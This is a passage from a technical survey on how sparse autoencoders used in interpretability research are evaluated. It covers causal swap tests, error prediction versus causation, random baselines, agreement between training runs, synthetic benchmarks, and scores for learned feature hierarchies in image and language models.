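Causal interventions test whether the model uses a part. In RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, researchers might try to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

Suppose an SAE represents the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the strengths below. The researchers copy the values of the two country latents from Tokyo to Paris.

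| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Paris after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| French language | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Japanese language | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital city | 2 | 2 | 2 |

They decode the last column into an activation and insert it into the model at the token "Paris". The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The cause score measures how often the intended answer changes, the isolation score measures how often the other answers stay the same, and the final score is their average. If the SAE had a single latent for everything French, no choice of latents could change the country without also changing the language.

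On real SAEs, nobody knows in advance which latents to copy, so the researchers train a mask on 7,000 labelled examples to choose them. The Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested scored 0.68 on cause and 0.71 overall. A supervised method that could also learn its own directions reached 0.87.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses the same kind of swap for variables inside a task. Suppose the correct answer is at B in one multiple-choice prompt and at D in another. If researchers copy the part that holds the answer's position from the D prompt to the B prompt, the model should choose D, although the correct answer is still at B. Shafran and colleagues reported much higher scores on this multiple-choice test for supervised directions than for SAEs.

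A successful swap shows that the chosen latents together carry the variable, but not that each latent is a unit, because a mask can combine many latents that are meaningless alone. The result also applies only to the prompts tested, and the adversarial ablations of weight components show that parts can pass an ordinary intervention test but fail a more demanding one.

### Predicting an error and causing it

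Latents that predict a behaviour do not necessarily cause it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguished prediction from causation for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, eight datasets, and public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

Classifiers based on the latents predicted wrong answers fairly well. Given one wrong and one right answer, they ranked the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 72% of the time. But a latent could help only because it fires when the correct option has the label A, or when the prompt uses a certain format. The researchers therefore reordered the options, changed the prompt templates, and discarded latents that depended too much on such details. Of 81,304 candidates from parts of the prompt that don't depend on knowing the answer, 2,205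 passed the filters. The researchers chose 55 of these to test, partly by how each latent's direction aligned with the answer letters.

They then changed one latent at a time, setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or increasing it by one of three amounts. The table shows how many answers changed. The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the last column gives the average size of the change in margin, regardless of direction.

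| Latents and place | Interventions | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected, question | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected, options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random, options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |

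Intervening on the selected latents in the question and the options moved the margin more than intervening on random active latents did, and corrected a larger share of errors. But across more than 41,000 interventions on the selected latents in those positions, 35 errors were corrected and 36 correct answers became wrong. At the last token, intervening on the selected latents moved the margin less than intervening on random ones did.

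Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting hallucinations. Its latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than any in the table, but 3,650 interventions corrected only five errors and made nine correct answers wrong. About 95% of the latents failed the check for dependence on format and similar details. They predicted errors only slightly better than randomly chosen latents did, scoring 0.775 compared with 0.761 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

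So a latent can predict errors, and even shift the model's preferences, without causing the errors. The experiment changed only one latent at a time, though, so a group of latents might still cause them.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The near-tie with random latents shows why these scores need a baseline. One option is to train an SAE on an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports that SAEs can find interpretable latents even there. This can happen because a network with random weights still produces similar activations each time a word occurs. A latent that fires on "rugby" could therefore get a good description because it tracks a regularity in the text, even though the network has no concept of rugby.

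Other researchers keep the trained network and replace the learned features with random ones. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that these random baselines match trained SAEs on description scores, sparse probing and causal editing. If this result holds generally, a high score on any of these tests is weak evidence that training the SAE uncovered the network's parts. The SAEs in SAEBench outperform single entries of the residual stream, but that is a much easier test.

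### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary lists the network's own parts, retraining the dictionary from different random weights should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

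By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Even with nine SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in just one run. Many of these "orphans" were easy to interpret, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same latent. For example, one orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10.

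Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much higher agreement is possible and that researchers should report it routinely. They measure agreement by the average similarity of the paired decoder directions, ignoring their signs.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from Pythia-160M | MLP output, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
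| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Measure | Share of latents above 0.7 on both sides | Average decoder similarity |
| Agreement for TopK SAEs | 42% | 0.80 |

The two results are closer than they look because they use different measures. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.4, the average would be 0.73, even though 40% of the latents had no real match. But the measures explain only part of the difference. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most of the latents did have a fairly close match. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

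Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raised agreement, while larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents lowered it. Both they and Song and colleagues found that latents that fire often tend to be more stable. In Song and colleagues' experiments, average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most common. Agreement was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs in one paper, and lower in the other.

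The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction but shared only 2% of its latents, by the same 0.7 rule. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%. Some of the remaining gap may not be due to a lack of data, because two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds would probably also disagree on many latents.

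*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which studied two models that turn whole texts into vectors, reports the highest agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median for PCA was 1%, so similarity between the collections is not enough to explain the overlap. These figures compare only decoder directions, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose used.

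Agreement between runs can't show that the shared parts are correct, because two runs can make the same mistake. For example, the sparsity penalty rewards absorption in every run. PCA returns the same components each time it is run on the same data, but those components may not be features of the network.

### Data with planted features

Researchers can directly check whether a method recovers the right directions from artificial activations, such as those used to test absorption and matching pursuit, because they built the activations from known directions.

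Song and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE with 16 latents and k = 3 recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But nobody knows the right dictionary size for a language model. An SAE with 160 latents for 80 features still recovered the features well (0.95), but separate runs agreed less (0.77) because several latents could represent the same feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60.

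SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is more realistic. It has 16,384 features, some much more common than others, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on it, each with 4,096 latents, and their average similarity to the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

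The known answers also make it possible to check the evaluation methods themselves. Sparse probing tracked dictionary quality reasonably well, but with 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so the scores couldn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. The test for removing a spurious concept did much worse. At its standard setting, a dictionary made of the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

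Success on artificial data may not carry over to a real network, because the data is built on the assumption that activations are sums of separate directions. If a network stores months as a ring or in some other arrangement, the benchmark won't show how well an SAE works on it. Matching pursuit, for example, did well on a planted hierarchy but badly on absorption in GPT-2. Even small changes to the artificial data can matter. Across variants of SynthSAEBench, the correlation between the spurious-concept test and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10.

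### Comparison with simpler tools

Several studies have tested whether SAEs are useful for practical tasks, and Chanin summarises two from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, even with little data, wrong labels or a change in the kind of input, where a dictionary of meaningful features might have been expected to help. Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that steering with SAE latents worked less well than either prompting or adding the difference between the average activations with and without a concept.

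These results help in choosing a tool, but they are weak evidence about whether the latents are real. The simple classifier learns from labels for the exact concept it has to detect, while the SAE learned its dictionary without such labels. A prompt can draw on everything the model has learned, so prompting could beat steering even if the steering direction were exactly right.

One reply is that SAEs have a different use. Peng and colleagues (2025), whom Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite, argue that researchers should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. A fair test would compare how many true, previously unnoticed facts about a model researchers find with an SAE with how many they find by reading the same texts without one. Latents that change from run to run would matter less for this purpose, if researchers confirm each discovery by other means.

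### What several passes show together

Suppose a latent for "France" appears in most training runs, a judge can use its description to predict when it fires, and swapping it changes the country a model names but not the language. Suppose also that swapping random latents of similar strength doesn't have this effect. It would then be reasonable to say that the model uses information along this direction to determine which country to name. The swap shows that the model uses the direction, the repeated runs make it unlikely that the latent is an accident of one run, and the random latents show that the effect is specific.

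A latent that passes these tests could still be divisible, fail to cover some cases of its concept, or belong to a dictionary whose other latents are worse. The latent for "starts with S" in Gemma-2-2B, for example, doesn't fire on "short", but it could probably pass the same tests on most words. Tests that start from the latent's own activity tend to miss this fault, because finding it requires looking at inputs where the latent should fire but doesn't.

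### Whether there is one correct decomposition

These tests would be easier to interpret if every network had exactly one correct set of parts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that a network does under two conditions. Every activation must be exactly a sum of at most K out of M directions, and the inputs must include every combination of K features in a wide variety of strengths. No other suitable dictionary of M directions can then describe all the activations with K active entries each. No suitable dictionary of that size can describe them all with fewer than K, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K on some input.

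In a "suitable" dictionary, different sparse combinations always give different activations. The dictionary of "blue", "circle" and "blue circle" from earlier is not suitable, because it can describe (3, 4) either as 3 of "blue" plus 4 of "circle" or as 5 of "blue circle". Ordinary SAE training does not rule out such dictionaries. Real SAEs also leave some error, whereas the theorem assumes an exact sum.

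Hierarchies break the condition about combinations, because no input is a poodle without being a dog. If the parent has direction p and strength s, and the child has direction c and strength t, then for any number λ

s·p + t·c = (s + λt)·p + t·(c − λp)

The two sides use different child directions and different parent strengths but give the same activation. When both strengths are 1 and λ = −δ, this is the range of absorbing SAEs described earlier. If λ is zero or positive, both latents fire on the same inputs as before. The activations can therefore determine when the parent and child are active without determining the child's direction.

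SAEs can divide curved features in even more ways. Suppose the months form a flat ring, and one SAE covers it with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reconstruct every month exactly with two active latents. Paulo and Belrose's rule would count none of the latents as shared, because the closest directions have a cosine of only 0.5. Song and colleagues' measure would give perfect agreement, because it ignores signs and each direction has an exact opposite in the other SAE. Neither result shows that the SAEs cover the same plane but divide it differently.

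Something similar may happen in language models. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in subspaces that do reappear. In such cases, researchers could treat the subspace as the part they have found and the individual latents as one choice of axes for it.

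## Testing whether the nesting is real

A dictionary could contain reliable latents for "poodle", "dog" and "car" but a graph that puts "poodle" under "car". Every latent would pass the tests above, because those tests don't cover the links between latents. Until recently, researchers who proposed a new hierarchical method usually evaluated its links with their own criteria. Grandien and colleagues proposed seven common requirements, turned them into scores that need no labels, and used the scores to compare six kinds of SAE.

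### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

In their hierarchies, a child is something more specific within the scope of its parent, and its presence usually implies the parent's. This is looser than being a kind of the parent. Their example puts "tennis racket" under "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. A graph could therefore meet all seven requirements and still mix kinds with parts and equipment.

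| Requirement | What it means for "tennis" and "tennis racket" |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Each latent matches something a person can recognise |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" have tennis in common |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does |
| Activation dominance | When both fire, "tennis" usually fires at least as strongly |
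| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, at least one of its children often fires too |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its children do |

The scores for the first three use embeddings, the vectors that an image model assigns to images. For interpretability, Grandien and colleagues borrow the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight given to pairs in which both images make the latent fire strongly. A racket latent should score higher than a tennis latent, because photographs of rackets resemble each other more than photographs of rackets, courts and crowds do. The abstractness score is the share of parent-child links in which the child has the higher monosemanticity score, and chance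 would give 0.5. For sibling similarity, they average the embeddings of the 20 images on which each child fires most strongly, then compare the siblings' averages.

The other four scores need only the strengths at which latents fire. If a_p is the parent's strength and a_c the child's, they are:

- activation implication = P(a_p > 0, given that a_c > 0)
- activation dominance = P(a_p ≥ a_c, given that both are above 0)
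- refinement frequency = P(at least one child fires, given that a_p > 0)
- conditional correlation = the Spearman correlation between a_p and the largest a_c, over the inputs where at least one child fires

A Spearman correlation compares how two lists rank the same inputs. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The strengths in this table are invented to show how the scores work.

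| Image | Tennis | Tennis racket | Tennis serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Tennis racket" fires on five images and "tennis" fires on four of them, so activation implication for this pair is 0.8. Of the four images where both fire, "tennis" is weaker only on image 3, so activation dominance is 0.75. "Tennis" fires on six images, and on four of those at least one of its children also fires, so refinement frequency is 0.67.

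On images 1 to 5, the strongest child fires at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, while the parent, "tennis", fires at 6, 5, 3, 4 and 0. The conditional correlation is −0.9. It is still −0.8 without image 5, where "tennis" does not fire, so the parent gets weaker as its children get stronger even on images where it still fires.

### Six kinds of SAE on images

Grandien and colleagues trained their SAEs on images from CC3M, a large set of captioned web images. They used whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, and patch activations from a middle-to-late layer of Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that handles both images and text. For CLIP and DINOv2, they built each graph from 500,000 images and computed the scores on another 500,000. Gemma produces 280 patch activations per image, so they used 50,000 images for its graph and 70,000 for its scores. Every dictionary had about 6,144 latents, and they kept at most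 the 64 strongest on each input when building and scoring the graphs.

H-SAE comes with its own links. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues used the co-firing method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. They linked a parent to a child if the parent fired on at least 90% of the child's inputs, weighting each input by how strongly the child fired on it. In the invented table, the strengths of "tennis racket" add up to 18, but only 11 of that, or 61%, comes from images where "tennis" also fires, so the pair would get no link. "Tennis serve" would be linked to "tennis" because "tennis" fires on the only image where "tennis serve" fires.

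The rule therefore excludes most cases of ordinary absorption before scoring starts. These five methods could hardly have scored low on activation implication, so the size of the graph is more informative than a high score. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP.

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents at depth three or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
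| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested active latents | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

A latent at depth three has both a parent and a grandparent. EWG-SAE sorts its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties.

The plain TopK SAE did well on meaning, although nothing in its training refers to levels. Child features were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. But children rarely fired when their parents did, and the activation strengths of parents and children matched poorly. EWG-SAE did no better than the plain SAE and was often slightly worse.

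The two Matryoshka designs gave very different results. Bussmann and colleagues' design uses nested dictionaries. The latents in its graph were mostly abstract, and children were more specific than their parents about as often as expected by chance. Zaigrajew and colleagues' design uses nested numbers of active latents. Its parents and children fired together more consistently, and its graph had many more levels.

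This is surprising, because in the example with p and c, nesting the number of active latents rewarded absorption. The settings may explain the difference. The strictest level allowed 64 active latents, the same number as the TopK SAE, and the other seven levels allowed more. Training therefore put more weight than TopK training did on reconstructions where a parent and its child could both fire with little penalty.

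The extra depth may also be less impressive than it looks. Specificity rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly changed below that. About 1,700 latents in this SAE had a sibling that fired alongside them on more than half of the images where either fired. Siblings that represent different kinds of the same thing should rarely fire together, so many of these may be near-duplicates. The SAE's advantage in depth over TopK was also smaller on DINOv2, where it had 315 latents at depth three or more and TopK had 102.

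Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction despite its empty graph, leaving 6% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings unexplained compared with 11% for TopK. On Gemma-4, it produced one parent with its children in two of three runs and nothing in the third. Its CLIP graph from masked cosine similarity had an activation dominance of 0.94, although only 3% of the children were more specific than their parents. A parent can therefore fire more strongly than its children almost every time without being related to them.

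H-SAE's child latents fired often, but its abstractness score was close to zero, well below chance, because many of them fired on images with nothing obvious in common. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the images for one of its children showed no shared concept. Sibling similarity would have hidden this problem without a baseline, because any two H-SAE latents had an average similarity of 0.85 on CLIP, compared with 0.61 for TopK, probably since averages over mixed sets of images are similar to each other.

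### Soft absorption

The negative correlation in the invented table is an example of what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. The parent still fires when its child does, but it fires more weakly when the child fires more strongly. Grandien and colleagues found a positive average correlation for every SAE that gave a graph, but each SAE also had many parents with negative correlations. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

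The absorbing SAEs in the proof by Chanin and colleagues show how this can happen. The parent's encoder row is p − δc, so on an activation s·p + t·c the parent latent fires at

s − δt

until this reaches zero. Suppose s = 4 and δ = 0.5. As t rises from 2 to 6, the parent's strength falls from 3 to 1, although the activation contains the same amount of the parent feature throughout. At t = 8 the parent stops firing, which is ordinary absorption. On this account the two faults have a single cause, and a test that only asks whether the parent fires will miss it until t reaches 8.

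The fault matters to anyone who uses a latent's strength as a measurement. The "tennis" latent would activate less strongly on a photograph with a prominent racket, and turning it down would leave some of the tennis content in the racket latent.

A negative correlation can also arise without absorption. Grandien and colleagues normalise the embeddings before training. If this gives every embedding the same length, a larger child component leaves less room for the parent component. For example, one image's embedding might contain 0.8 of p and 0.6 of c, and another's 0.6 of p and 0.8 of c. Both have length one, and even in a perfect dictionary the parent latent would fall as the child latent rises. Comparing the parent latent with a separate probe for the parent concept would help to distinguish this effect from absorption.

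They also note that a child can reasonably fire more strongly than its parent. For example, a model may have higher confidence that an image shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore judge dominance and correlation over a whole dataset and don't expect them to hold for every image.

### Limits of the comparison

Five of the six methods get their links from co-firing, meaning which latents fire together, and Cao and colleagues showed that this can connect latents with unrelated meanings. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that co-firing covers only one of their seven requirements, so a different rule might find a better graph in the same dictionary. When they varied the threshold and how they pruned the graph, the methods ranked in roughly the same order. This makes the ranking more convincing, but all of these variants still relied on co-firing.

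Whole-image embeddings make the problem worse. Wittenmayer and colleagues designed the method for image patches and warned that, on whole images, it might link "cow" to "field" just because cows often stand in fields. Two of the three models in the comparison used whole images. The results for Gemma's patches showed similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring.

The scores for meaning have their own weakness, since they treat similarity between embeddings as similarity in meaning. To check them, Grandien and colleagues used the ImageNet class hierarchy, treating each class as a latent that fires on that class's images. The hierarchy's links scored 0.94 on abstractness, so that score follows the levels of a real taxonomy.

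But the check is easier to pass than it seems. Suppose images of the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 and images of different classes 0.4. Pooling two equally large classes gives a category with an average of about 0.6, lower than either class alone. This would happen with unrelated classes, such as kettles and lighthouses, as well as with related ones, such as poodles and terriers. A high abstractness score can show that one set is broader than another, but showing that its members belong together requires sibling similarity. The ImageNet siblings scored 0.86 on that measure. Scoring randomly grouped classes would show how high a score to expect by chance. The check doesn't cover the four firing scores.

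The low score for H-SAE is also hard to generalise. Muchane and colleagues proposed and tested it for language models, while this comparison used only images. To keep the dictionaries the same size, Grandien and colleagues gave H-SAE 361 parents. Because 32 parents fire on each input, an average parent fires on about 9% of images, which makes it hard for parents to represent a concept as specific as "tennis". The result shows only that a built-in tree can fill up with meaningless children.

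### Ratings by people and by a language model

Asking people to judge the links avoids relying on embeddings. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries on CLIP's patches and linked its latents with a threshold of 0.75. They then showed annotators 990 linked pairs of latents and 110 random pairs, with each latent represented by three images with the relevant areas highlighted. Annotators rated how well the two latents in each pair were related, from 1 to 5. They rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

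However, the researchers excluded anyone who gave a random pair a score above 3. This removes careless annotators, but it also guarantees low scores for the random pairs, so they are no longer a fair baseline. "Related" is also a weak standard. "Cow" and "field" are related, and the answers don't show which latent in a pair is more general.

A second test did cover direction. For each of 1,000 linked pairs, GPT-5.5 judged whether each latent showed a consistent concept and, if so, which latent was the child.

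| Stage | Pairs left |
| --- | --- |
| Linked pairs | 1,000 |
| Both latents show a consistent concept | 727 |
| One is clearly the child of the other | 376 |
| The direction matches the graph | 300 |

Wittenmayer and colleagues report an accuracy of 80% (300 out of 376). This is a fair measure of whether the graph gets the direction right when there is one, and guessing would give 50%. It is too generous as a measure of the whole graph, because the judge confirmed only 30% of the links. The judge's instructions also counted a part as a child, such as a tail under "dog", so the confirmed links mix kinds and parts.

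The links can still help name latents. In a Matryoshka SAE, a later latent often stores only what it adds to earlier ones, and its direction can be hard to name alone. The word closest to one such direction was "Inspiron", a brand of computer. Adding the direction of its parent, "potatoes", gave the label "baked potato". For this pair, at least, the result fits the idea that the parent carries the general content and the child carries the detail.

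### Comparison with human taxonomies

Researchers can also compare a learned hierarchy with one that people have already written down. Pach and colleagues did this with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a full taxonomy of species. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with five groups of latents, whose sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most strongly and found the narrowest taxonomic category that each pair of images shared. On average, latents in later groups responded to images that shared narrower categories.

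The latents in a Matryoshka dictionary therefore tend to be ordered from general to specific. This is consistent with the poor abstractness score for nested dictionaries above, because Pach and colleagues averaged over whole groups and did not test links between individual latents. A latent for one family of birds could be in the right group even if no latent for birds fires with it.

A dictionary may also match a human taxonomy poorly because the model itself does not represent that taxonomy. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of DINOv2 and found that the ImageNet hierarchy appeared in the later layers, so a faithful dictionary for an early layer would lack it.

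In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) built trees directly from embeddings, without a dictionary. They averaged the embeddings of each class in 13 CLIP-like models, repeatedly merged the closest groups, and compared the resulting trees with human ones. Trees from the text encoders matched the human trees more closely than trees from the image encoders, although the image encoders distinguished classes better. One tree built from images grouped birds with deer. Grandien and colleagues use embeddings to judge which siblings are similar, so groupings like this could also distort their scores.

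The most detailed comparison for language models is in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, which examined 36 SAEs trained on a Gemma model. It looked for pairs in which one latent (the child) fires almost only where another (the parent) does. For a sample of these pairs, a language model wrote a rule describing each latent. A pair passed if the parent's rule matched the tokens where the child fires and the child's rule did not match the other tokens where the parent fires.

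| Share of tokens on which the parent fires | Pairs tested | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

When the researchers replaced the parent with another latent of the same size, no pair passed. Some of the original links are correct, such as those placing the latents for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. But 87% of children had a parent in the widest group, where almost every link failed. Co-firing therefore gives much better links if researchers keep only narrow parents, an easy correction that needs no labels.

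The same work also tested the reverse direction, from human categories to latents. It took 1,614 nested pairs of concepts, such as words starting with "tw" and words starting with "t", and assigned each concept the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of its tokens. Across all 36 SAEs, only 0.8% of the pairs stayed properly nested. In 39% of the pairs, both concepts got the same latent, and in 29%, the specific concept's latent lay outside the general one's.

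Words starting with "tw" fit under both the T latent and the smaller W latent, because the latents for single letters fire when the letter is near the start of a word, not only when it comes first. The learned hierarchy therefore gives this concept two parents, which the human hierarchy, a tree, doesn't allow. Nesting also failed for many lists of words with related meanings. Latents for weekdays or months often lay outside the latent for their wider group, such as "time", and 60% of such pairs were not nested, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size. Gemma may itself represent "a T near the start" instead of the human category, so these failures don't show that the SAEs are wrong about Gemma.

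A causal test can show whether the model treats the two levels differently. Zhang ran one on Pythia-160m, using the WordNet families described earlier. Adding the parent's direction to the activations in layer 6 made words for the parent category more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely, while random directions had much less effect. But adding a child's direction shifted the parent category by the same median amount. The experiment shows that the family as a whole affects the output, but gives no evidence that the model treats "fruit" and "apple" as separate levels. Such evidence would require an intervention that affects one without affecting the other.
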